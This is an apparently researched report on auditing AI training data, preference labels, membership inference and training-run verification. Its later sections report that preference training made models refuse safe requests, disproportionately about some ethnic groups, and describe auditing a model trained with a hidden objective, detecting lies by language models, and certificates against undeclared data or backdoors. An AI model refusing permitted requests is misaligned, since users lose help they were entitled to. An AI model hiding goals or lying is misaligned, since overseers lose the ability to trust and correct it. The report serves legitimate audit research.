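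CommonPool's face detector shows a milder version of this problem in practice. In the curators' tests, 75.9% of the things it marked as faces were faces, compared with 86.1% for a commercial detector from Amazon. Because the curators published these rates, readers can judge how far to trust the labels. A summary that gives only the number of items in each category is much harder to interpret, and neither the EU template nor California's law requires error rates for the classifiers used to produce such counts.

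### Whether the documentation failed or openness worked

One reading of these audits is that documentation is unreliable. LAION answered every question on a long form, and a conference's ethics review found no serious issues with its work, yet it distributed links to child abuse images for more than a year and a half. BookCorpus had been in use for about six years before anyone published a correct count of its books, and NudeNet had been available for about as long when the Canadian charity reported on it. In all three cases, developers had trained models on the data well before the audit. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION's data, and he knew of none that had been withdrawn.

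The episode can also be read as evidence that the system worked, because outsiders could open the data and correct the description. Schuhmann and colleagues had called their release the community's first chance to audit a dataset of that size. Thiel, who did not defend LAION, said his analysis was possible only because the dataset was open. He suspected that companies with secret datasets had the same problem to varying degrees. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, he later commended LAION for significant improvements.

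The evidence better supports the second reading as an explanation of how errors are found, because in almost every case the auditors needed the data or something close to it. The license audit is a partial exception, since it relied largely on web pages, papers and the creators' own terms. But the second reading gives little support to descriptions published without the data. If LAION had released only its datasheet, Thiel would have had nothing to scan, and probably no one would have refuted LAION's claim to have filtered out illegal content.

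Openness also put the people in the data at risk. CommonPool's face annotations are meant to let users blur faces, but they also let anyone extract those faces. A public list of links to private images exposes the people in them, even if no developer trains on the images. Giving vetted auditors access before release would avoid some of this harm. With Thiel's method, they can check for some material without viewing it, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking future datasets against lists of known abuse images during collection.

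LAION complained that it learned of Thiel's findings from a journalist one day before publication, whereas security researchers normally warn an organization first so that it can fix the fault. Its complaint about procedure was fair, and the delay may have left the links online longer. Scrutiny may also discourage disclosure, as it perhaps did at Stability AI. Google published everything needed to rebuild C4 in 2019, but included only one sentence about training data when it announced its PaLM 2 model in 2023. Hugging Face traced this change but did not establish that criticism caused it.

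No one knows whether private datasets are better documented than public ones. Large companies have more money for checking, and some may already use lists of known abuse images, but outsiders are less likely to catch their mistakes. The errors found in public datasets therefore don't provide an estimate of the error rate in company summaries, although small samples can miss rare material in both kinds of dataset.

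### Few tests of what the errors did to models

The audits mostly examined only the data. Dodge and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, which was built on a model that Google had trained on C4, for bias. They gave it 294,000 questions that forced a choice between two of 15 ethnicities. One question was whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver, with no information to decide it. The model's answers tended to favor "Jewish" and disfavor "Arab".

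Dodge and colleagues then counted emotionally charged words in the C4 paragraphs that mentioned each group. These words were positive 73.2% of the time near "Jewish" and 65.7% of the time near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. The pattern fits the model's answers, but the researchers say they did not show that it caused them. Testing this would require training a second model on data without the gap and checking whether the bias shrank. C4's list of cleaning rules would not have helped anyone predict the bias, although a list of its main news sources might have offered a weak hint.

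CommonPool's curators trained models with and without face blurring, and both sets performed about equally well. Models trained on blurred faces could still predict people's race and gender much better than chance, so an auditor who read "faces blurred" in a summary and concluded that the model could not infer race would have been wrong. The curators suggested that the models had used clues outside the face or had learned from faces the blurring tool missed. The later estimate of 100 million unblurred images makes the second explanation more plausible but does not rule out the first.

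The effect of the abuse images in LAION-5B is also uncertain. Stability AI said it had filtered LAION's data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), so its models may not have been trained on all of the images. Thiel's report, quoted by 404 Media, says their presence "likely does still exert influence" on what models produce. It adds that a model can combine the concepts of children and sexual activity without having been trained on any abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that the early Stable Diffusion models could produce such material partly because their training data included ordinary pictures of children and explicit pictures of adults.

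If that is right, the omission in LAION's documentation was not the main obstacle to predicting the danger. The documentation said that the dataset contained sexually explicit images and that people might appear in it. A reader with a basic knowledge of how image generators combine concepts could have predicted from this, without knowing about the 1,008 confirmed images, that a model trained on the unfiltered data might produce sexual images of children, and could have tested for it.

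## What preference labels say and what they reward

Preference labels bear more directly on a model's values than other training metadata, but even an accurate label can mislead an outsider. A rater who honestly picks the less harmful of two answers may be rewarding a thoughtful refusal or a string of punctuation, and the pair is labeled "harmless" either way. Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets, some of them several years old.

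### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model gives each answer a score, written *r*. To turn scores into predictions about raters, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If answer *a* scores 2.2 points more than answer *b*, *a* has a 90% chance. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to assign a higher probability to the raters' choices. The choices to which the model had assigned a low probability cause the largest adjustments. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, applies the same formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model.

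Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so anything the two answers have in common cancels out. The reward model learns only that one answer was preferred to the other, and both could be terrible.

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs labeled "harmless". Each pair contains a refusal and an answer with dangerous instructions, and raters chose the refusal in 90 of them. The scores fit these choices best when refusals score about 2.2 points higher than dangerous answers, because the natural logarithm of 90/10 is about 2.2.

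In these pairs, one answer always refuses and the other is always dangerous, so the reward model can fit the 2.2-point gap equally well by rewarding refusal, penalizing danger, or any mix of the two. The mix affects its scores when a son asks where to hide his father's car keys and the choice is between a refusal and a safe, useful suggestion.

| Points for refusing | Points for avoiding danger | Chance that the refusal beats the safe suggestion |
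| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 50% |

A simple reward model that can detect refusals and danger equally easily will tend to split the points evenly between them. Refusals are probably easier to detect because they repeat the same few phrases, so refusing would get more than half the points. A language model trained to earn high scores would then turn the son away more often, although no rater judged a question like his. The developer could prevent this by adding pairs in which a safe, useful answer beats a refusal. But an outsider who knew only that the company had 100 "harmless" pairs could not tell which row of the table applied.

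### What won in Anthropic's "harmless" pairs

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022, is the best-studied public example. Developers have used it to train more than 200 models. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the *more* harmful of two, ignoring everything else. The dataset labels the other answer "chosen", although nobody had recommended it. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get more varied conversations.

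Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmless part. They accepted the workers' ideas of harm and classified the chosen answers. In 11.8% of the conversations, the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the model was harmless because it failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing a row of symbols. The remaining 43.7% contained harmful answers that were chosen because the alternative was worse. The researchers labeled each conversation only once, so the percentages are uncertain, but borderline cases could hardly turn 11.8% into a majority.

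The workers also had very different ideas about what to provoke. Some asked about bestiality or violent crime, and one asked "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?" The dataset has no label for severity, so all these conversations count equally in training.

To find out what models learn from the pairs, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had little or no previous safety training. They tested them on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe requests that can look unsafe. Training on the helpful pairs alone left refusals of unsafe requests at 1.4% or less. Training on the full dataset raised them to between 44% and 63%, as intended, but also raised refusals of safe requests.

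| Model | Safe requests refused after training on helpful pairs | After training on all pairs | After training on all pairs except those that mention identity groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of these "refusals" were probably failed answers. A reply such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking" would have counted as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of answers from the fully trained GPT-2 model and 0.1% of answers from the version trained only on helpful pairs. This fits the hand audit, in which failed answers won far more often than proper refusals.

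Refusal rates differed widely between groups. Chehbouni and colleagues rewrote XSTest's questions about discrimination to mention 50 identity terms. The fully trained GPT-2 model refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The gap may arise because the two parts of the dataset cover very different subjects. The helpful part contains a lot about cooking and holidays and often uses words like "young", while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part. The helpful pairs therefore include few examples in which a good answer on a sensitive subject is preferred to a refusal, and the model needed such examples to learn to answer the son's question.

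Removing the pairs that mentioned identity groups lowered refusals for almost all the terms tested. This supports the explanation, but the test is not clean because the smaller dataset also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe requests.

Many researchers accepted the label as accurate. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset, and half of them mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a consequence of making models safe. Anthropic had described a possible trade-off as a limitation of its data. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a model can't both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. But better preference pairs could make a model less likely to refuse a safe question because it contains the word "Hispanic."

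### Sorting the pairs by value

Another way to audit preference data is to classify each record by the human value it involves. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, built a taxonomy for this purpose by searching nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for articles on "human value". They grouped what they found into seven categories:

- information seeking, for immediate practical use
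- wisdom and knowledge, for deeper understanding
- duty and accountability
- civility and tolerance
- empathy and helpfulness
- well-being and peace
- justice and the rights of people and animals

Five annotators labeled 6,501 records from Anthropic's dataset using the taxonomy. On a trial set of 200, they reached an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets. People checked 500 of its results and found 84% correct.

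| Category | Anthropic, chosen | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Knowledge ranked first in all three datasets. Information seeking ranked second in two and third in WebGPT, an OpenAI collection of answers to questions. Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on so few examples about justice or well-being will handle those subjects badly. This concern about coverage is reasonable, especially for models used in medicine or policing.

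The table gives little information about what raters rewarded, because the chosen and rejected answers in Anthropic's data have almost identical shares of each category. The categories mostly record what the user asked about. A question about where to get a flu shot counts as information seeking whichever answer the rater prefers, and anything two answers share cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each record, so in long conversations it may have missed the final answers, where the chosen and rejected versions differ. The analyses of WebGPT and Alpaca GPT-4 didn't use preference labels. For WebGPT, the researchers classified only the first answer to each question, and for Alpaca GPT-4 they classified instructions with a single answer each.

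Reading the records turned up answers that no count of categories would show. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the chosen answer suggested describing women as "Wombo". The annotators had filed records of this kind under civility and tolerance.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare the two answers in each pair on 40 traits, such as politeness, and then checked how often people had voted for the answer that showed more of each trait.

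The main measure, strength, multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait applies. It runs from −1 to 1. In 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024, voters most favored structured formatting (0.17) and longer answers (0.16). Containing less harmful information scored −0.02, so voters look indifferent to it.

But strength is always close to zero for a trait that rarely applies, and the two answers differed in harmfulness in only 6% of the pairs. Judging by the agreement figures, voters chose the less harmful answer in about a third of those pairs. The table below shows the same conversion for two other traits and two other datasets. PRISM contains conversations about controversial subjects with people from many countries, and MultiPref has ratings from experts and non-experts.

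| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less harmful answer won | 34% | 67% | 69% |
| Answer that refused won | 13% | 59% | 34% |
| Longer answer won | 58% | 68% | 64% |

Raters in all three datasets chose the answer they thought was better, but refusals won 59% of the time in one dataset and 13% in another. An outsider who saw only the label "preferred" would have no reason to expect that difference. The type of rater mattered less than the dataset. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts had similar preferences, although non-experts favored long answers somewhat more. GPT-4 Turbo, which also rated the pairs, favored long answers the most.

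The figures for refusals are probably more reliable than those for harm. Findeis and colleagues compared the language model's judgments with their own on ten traits. The model did very well on refusals, but harmfulness was not among the ten. Voters can also have a good reason to reject a refusal, such as getting a lecture in response to an ordinary question. Such votes would lower the Arena figure even if no voter wanted harmful content.

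*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also found worrying votes. The study used sparse autoencoders, programs that break the numerical representation of a text into features, many of which people can describe in words. Its method finds the features on which paired answers differ, then identifies those that predict the raters' choices. It needs no list of traits in advance, so it can find preferences that nobody thought to look for. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable preference in six well-known datasets.

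Movva and colleagues found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. When the researchers relabeled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between votes and traits, because it shows that changing the labels changed the resulting model. The relabeling required access to the individual pairs, since a summary of the dataset would not have identified which ones to change.

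*What's In My Human Feedback?* also distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. Raters may care a great deal about politeness, but their choices can't show it if both answers in every pair are polite. A company could truthfully report that its raters valued honesty even if they almost never had to choose between an honest answer and a flattering one.

### Recovering written principles from the choices

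In constitutional AI, a developer writes principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from the judgments and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

1. A language model reads each pair, sees which answer won, and proposes rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
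2. A program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule, chosen at random, from each group.
4. A language model applies each surviving rule to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the rule as irrelevant.
5. The program discards rules that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the best few, usually five.

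The resulting principles read like a short alignment target, except that they come from the raters' choices. To test them, the researchers counted how often a language model judge picked the same answers as the original raters, with and without the principles.

| Pairs | Agreement with principles | Agreement without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented, with arbitrary tastes such as cats over dogs | 86.7% | 37.8% |
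| Invented, favoring false, useless and rude answers | 84.4% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval, with people's real choices | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| AlpacaEval, with every choice reversed | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| PRISM, one regional group's choices | 77.2% | 58.3% |

The invented pairs show that the method can recover simple rules when they exist. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 general comparisons, the principles made the judge slightly worse at predicting people's choices. The judge already agreed with most of those choices without the principles, so the 68.5% is weak evidence that the principles explain anything. The reversed choices are a better test because they conflict with the judge's default choices, and the principles helped a great deal on them. In a larger run with all 648 pairs reversed, the judge matched 61.5% of the choices with the principles and 33.8% without them. Even in these successful tests on real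 comparisons, the principles failed to reproduce about a third of the choices.

The PRISM result comes from only 30 pairs, and the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs that produced them. Still, it suggests that outsiders could use the method to help explain a group's preferences. Earlier work had found that people born in one region liked a particular model unusually well, but hadn't explained why. The recovered principles suggested that they liked short answers. Principles from a second group, whose members often wanted more detail, predicted the first group's choices no better than chance. The method is also cheap, since the researchers estimated that repeating their main experiments would cost about $52.

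The more serious problem is that very different sets of principles can fit the same choices equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Of six runs on AlpacaEval's real choices, three produced a principle favoring wordy or redundant answers, and one produced a principle favoring concise ones. Each run used a different sample of pairs, which accounts for some of the variation. Findeis and colleagues therefore say that we can't tell what the raters were thinking from a principle that fits their choices, and warn that someone could pick whichever principles support a prejudice about a group.

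Two auditors could thus publish opposing accounts of a company's preference data that both predict the raters' choices fairly well. They could settle some disagreements by collecting new pairs on which their principles lead to different answers, as in the example of the son's car keys. But an auditor may not need to know the raters' reasons to make a complaint. If a harmful principle predicts the choices well, a reward model could learn it from them even if no rater had it in mind.

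Recovered principles can also make the data seem less harmful than it is. Findeis and colleagues ran their method on samples of Anthropic's harmless pairs, and every set of principles included one against promoting illegal acts. Yet Chehbouni and colleagues found harmful content in 43.7% of the chosen answers. These findings can both be correct, because a principle that picks the less harmful answer in every pair would fit the data perfectly even if all the answers were harmful.

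### What the labels would have told an outsider

The audits differ in how much they revealed beyond what a careful reader could have learned from the labels and a short description of each dataset.

| Data | What the labels and a description would have told | What took the pairs to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's harmless part | Workers judged which of two answers did more harm | Most winning answers were failures or were themselves harmful |
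| WebGPT | People compared answers to questions | Little about preferences, since the audit did not use them |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors voted for the answer they liked | Voters usually rejected refusals and often chose the more harmful answer |
| AlpacaEval | Annotators preferred one answer to another | Candidate principles, some of them contradictory |

The label names were the least informative part. Rater instructions would have helped much more, at least for Anthropic's data. Someone who knew that workers only had to pick the more harmful answer could have predicted that gibberish would rank above an insult, and that a model might learn to be safe by answering badly, but not that failures would make up 44.5% of the winning answers or that the resulting models would refuse questions about some ethnic groups much more often than questions about age.

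*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on training models that handle images as well as text, instructs annotators to ignore ethics and safety when they score helpfulness, and to give a bare refusal a score of 0. Annotators judge separately which answer is safer. From these instructions, an outsider can work out that an answer with a high "helpful" score may be dangerous, which the label alone does not suggest.

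Rater instructions are less useful where raters follow their own tastes, as on Chatbot Arena. An outsider would need statistics computed from the preference pairs, such as how often raters compared a refusal with a safe, useful answer and how often they preferred the refusal. These statistics would not settle how the model behaves elsewhere, since training on one value can change others, but a company could publish them without releasing any conversations.

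## What outsiders can verify with a description, with the data and with the model

Suppose a company published statistics on its preference pairs, including how often its raters chose a refusal over a safe, useful answer. An outsider with only that document could check whether the figures add up and whether they fit the company's other statements. Such checks sometimes expose a problem, as with OpenAI's claim that its web crawling began two years before the company existed. But carefully invented figures would pass these checks, so outsiders usually need the data or the model to tell whether a description is true.

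### Use and completeness

Shen and colleagues use "precision" for confirming that the developer used the listed data and "recall" for confirming that it used nothing else. Recall is harder to check because the unlisted data could include private texts that an outsider has never seen. Finding one unlisted text that the developer used would show that the list is incomplete, but failing to find one, however many texts the outsider tests, could not confirm that the list is complete.

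Someone auditing a model's values needs a complete account of its training data, because a dataset of about 1,000 examples, the size used in Chen and colleagues' forecasting experiments, can change how a model behaves. A company could omit a dataset that small from its summary without changing any of the rounded totals.

Some entries are too vague to test at all. Shen and colleagues think nobody could query a model to verify the general figures California asks for, such as a range for the number of data points. A regulator could check a processing note by reading the filtering code and a count of labels by opening the dataset. Confirming even a developer's yes or no about a single book requires access to the data.

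### Testing whether a model trained on a text

Membership inference is the main way to test whether a model was trained on a particular text without the developer's help. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next word, on the texts in its training data. The simplest test therefore treats low loss on a text as a sign that the text was in the training data. This test would wrongly flag a nursery rhyme that wasn't in the data, because the rhyme is easy to predict anyway. Better tests correct for difficulty, for example by comparing the model's loss on the text with a second model's loss on the same text, or with its own loss on slightly altered versions.

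Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, using models trained on the Pile. They compared texts from the training set with texts that the Pile's makers had held out. No test reached an AUROC of 0.6, except on computer code from GitHub, where the best result was about 0.72. The models were trained on most texts only about once, so they had little chance to memorize any one of them. The held-out texts also overlapped with the training set, which contained, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles.

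Some earlier studies reported much better results. Duan and colleagues suspect that these studies compared old texts with newer ones, so a test could succeed by detecting a text's age.

Stronger tests did only somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a method that estimates what loss to expect by training many reference models, some with a given text and some without it. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and a billion parameters. When the models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition made detection easier: for one small model, the AUROC was 0.620 after one pass through a dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Few outsiders could use this method on a commercial model,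 since they would have to train many similar models.

It is also unclear what counts as being in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that completed passages word for word, even though the passages were not in their training data by the usual measure of shared word sequences. In some of these experiments, the researchers had deliberately trained the models on shorter fragments. A company could therefore truthfully deny having trained on a text that its model can recite. Conversely, Duan and colleagues found that when they changed a few words in a training text, the tests classified it as new with high confidence.

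Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches training data for exact phrases would miss paraphrases and translations. This matters in court, where a judge has allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data. It also matters for auditing values, because a model probably learns much the same lesson from a paraphrased essay in praise of obedience as from the original.

### The risk of false accusations

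An outsider who believes that a model was trained on a text still has to convince a judge or a regulator. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference cannot do this for a commercial model because nobody knows its false positive rate. Measuring that rate would require a version of the model trained without the text, which only the developer could produce.

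The obvious substitutes are unreliable. Texts written after the model's training ended differ from older ones in subject and vocabulary. An author could compare a published article with an unpublished draft, but other people quote and discuss published articles, and a model trained on those discussions might predict the article well without having trained on the article itself.

Zhang and colleagues recommend three alternatives, which are planting random text in advance, watermarking the data, and getting the model to reproduce a long passage. The mathematics of the first is simple. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, the site measures how well the model predicts that number and ranks it against all *N* numbers the site could have chosen. A model that trained without the number has no reason to favor it, so the chance that it lands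 in the top *k* is at most

*k* / *N*.

With a billion possible numbers, the real one would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the top 1,000 by luck. A vendor that supplies training data to an AI company could plant numbers in the same way. The method works only for people who planted numbers in their data beforehand. It can prove that the data was used in training, but it can't show that a list of sources is complete.

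### Stronger signals in fine-tuning data

Outsiders can also pool weak evidence from many passages. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester has several documents. Niu, Ge and Huang built on this idea in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026). They split long documents into passages, combined several signals for each passage, and compared each document's score with the scores of documents they knew the developer had not used.

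| Study | Data tested | Times the model saw each text | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duan and colleagues | The Pile, apart from GitHub | About once | Below 0.6 |
| Hayes and colleagues | C4 web pages | Once | 0.547 to 0.699 |
| Niu and colleagues | Scientific papers in the Pile | About once | 0.755 |
| Niu and colleagues | Synthetic articles used in fine-tuning | Ten times | 0.848 |
| Niu and colleagues | Medical questions and answers used in fine-tuning | Twice | 0.970 |

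The pretraining result is better than the result from loss alone, which scored 0.534 on the same scientific papers. It is still too weak to support most accusations about single documents. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unused papers, the method caught 15.6% of the used ones. If a publisher tested 1,000 papers and the developer had used 100 of them, the method would correctly flag about 16 and wrongly flag about 9.

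The method was much better at judging whole collections. When the developer had used half of a collection of 100 papers, a test of the whole collection detected this essentially every time. A separate procedure for identifying individual items, which aimed to keep false accusations below 10%, found fewer than a tenth of the used papers but about three-quarters of the used medical records.

The stronger results on fine-tuning data are encouraging for auditors of values, since much of the training that directly targets a model's conduct happens after pretraining. But to run the tests, an auditor must see the probability the model assigns to each word, which a chat window does not show. For fine-tuning data, the auditor must also be able to query the model as it was before fine-tuning. The tests also require some documents that the auditor knows the developer used, perhaps identified with the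 developer's help, and others that the auditor knows it did not use.

The unused documents have to resemble the documents being tested. When Niu and colleagues filled the comparison set with long medical answers, the share of false accusations rose above the 10% limit in collections with few used records.

None of the four datasets contained preference labels, which may be harder to trace. A developer that uses a reward model may never train the language model on the text of the labelled pairs of answers. The language model learns from the reward model's scores on its own new answers, so a test of the finished model might find little trace of pairs that strongly influenced it.

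### What a developer can prove about a training run

A developer can produce evidence during training to support its claims about the data it used. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call a procedure for this a proof of training data and describe a six-step version.

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every item in the dataset. It combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed, which fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
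2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives a trusted verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the data order match it.
5. For each segment between two checkpoints, the verifier tests whether the model had briefly become unusually good at predicting the data it had just seen.
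6. The verifier retrains a few suspicious or randomly chosen segments and compares the results with the saved weights.

The seed stops a developer from inventing a history for a finished model, for example by claiming that training began with the final weights. It also ties the order of the data to its content, so changing one bit of one item would change the whole order, and the checkpoints would no longer match it. Excluding retraining, the quick tests in the fourth and fifth steps take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data.

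The experiments, mostly on a small version of GPT-2, again showed that it is easier to check whether the claimed data was used than whether the claim was complete. The test in the fifth step detected when a developer had secretly skipped data it claimed to use, even when the missing share was small. It did not detect secretly added data, because the verifier could not test for texts it did not know about. But the additions changed the weights by an unusual amount, so the verifier could identify which segment to retrain, and retraining exposed them.

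The smallest addition in these experiments was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. A thousand fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each would be about 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that it can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. Retraining never reproduces the weights exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches and can miss a small addition.

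The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on scores for answers it has just produced. The developer can't commit to that data in advance because it doesn't exist yet. This is a serious gap in auditing values, since developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Another obstacle is that the verifier sees the company's data, code and weights, which xAI and others have worked hard to keep secret.

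### Certificates of completeness

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses undeclared additions to the data more directly. It describes a program that runs alongside training and records a fingerprint of the data and the weights at every update. The program replays a random sample of updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. The resulting certificate lets outsiders check whether a particular text was in the training run without seeing how the developer trained the model. The developer can keep undeclared data secret, but outsiders will see from the certificate that some was used.

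Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of updates and detected nearly all additions of a size that earlier research on data poisoning found large enough to matter. They spread these additions evenly through training. The chance of catching a cheat follows the same formula as finding rare material in a random sample, so replaying 1% of updates has a 95% chance of detecting cheating in 300 updates but less than a 10% chance of detecting it in ten. A verifier could ask for more replays during fine-tuning, where a small dataset has the most influence. Replaying every update would roughly double the computation, which might be acceptable for a short run.

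The system slowed training by at most 19% for the largest model tested, which had two billion parameters. It relies on a program inside the developer's own computers and assumes the developer can't forge or alter that program. A developer must run the system during training, so it can't certify models that already exist.

Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust because they let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the proofs can cover every update in a run, and that the natural place to start is fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a fixed model. They still require a lot of computation. One system that Liu and Sharma cite needs up to a second per update for a model with only ten million parameters.

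All these methods verify data, but they don't show whether a description of the data is accurate. A certificate could prove that the conversation in the dementia example was in the training set with the label "harmless", but not that the label was right or that the rater followed the instructions. Someone would still have to read at least a sample of the data and compare it with what the company had published.

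### Finding a hidden objective

Even with a true and complete record of the data, an auditor still has to work out what the model learned. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), giving them a model with a hidden objective to uncover. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

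The result fits the argument by Casper and colleagues that query access is not enough. It doesn't show how much the training data helped, because the successful team also had the weights. That team might have found the objective by searching the data for odd patterns, by studying the model's internal activity, or by using one to decide what to look for in the other. The other team's failure could also have been partly bad luck.

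Neither team worked from only a description of the data, so the experiment does not measure the value of training metadata. A suitable experiment would give several teams the same query access to a model and vary what else they received.

| Additional material | What a better result than queries alone would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Dataset summary, labels and rater instructions | Published metadata helps auditors find objectives |
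| Training data | The texts themselves are useful without the weights |
| Weights | Studying the model's internal activity is useful without the data |
| Weights and training data | The combination is useful, though not necessarily both parts |

Who writes the description would also matter. A researcher who wants the auditors to succeed might mention the documents that revealed the objective, while a company with something to hide could describe them blandly or leave them out. The experiment should therefore include misleading and incomplete descriptions as well as honest ones.

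### When more queries can replace access

Companies rarely give outsiders their models' weights, so auditors need to know whether other resources can replace them. Goyal and colleagues measured how far three resources can substitute for one another: access to the model's internal activity, the number of queries, and computing power. They call the second resource "data", meaning queries to the model and its responses, and leave the value of access to training data to future work.

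For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it received, and its size.

| Task | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | Cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough |
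| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | Raised AUROC by about 0.19 from 0.50 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies by a language model | Raised AUROC by about 0.13 with the first internal layer | Raised it by 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, and the third used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Unequal treatment of groups shows up in a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it with enough queries and no access to the model's internals. When a developer swaps in the response to another input, the output looks plausible, and a probe given only the final prediction did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries.

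Lie detection was in between. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's internal activity. With access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92 using 100 conversations and reached 0.98 using 3,000. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internal activity could therefore make up for much of the loss by allowing many more queries, at least for this task.

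The lie-detection probes did not transfer well. With the most queries and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, which was a false answer to a factual question after an instruction to deceive. They averaged 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who stated a harmful purpose. More queries often made the transfer worse, perhaps because the probes became too specialized. An auditor of values would face the same difficulty, since a probe that detects dishonesty about facts might miss flattery. Metadata could help if it showed which kinds of conversation the developer had trained on and which it had neglected, but these experiments used no metadata.

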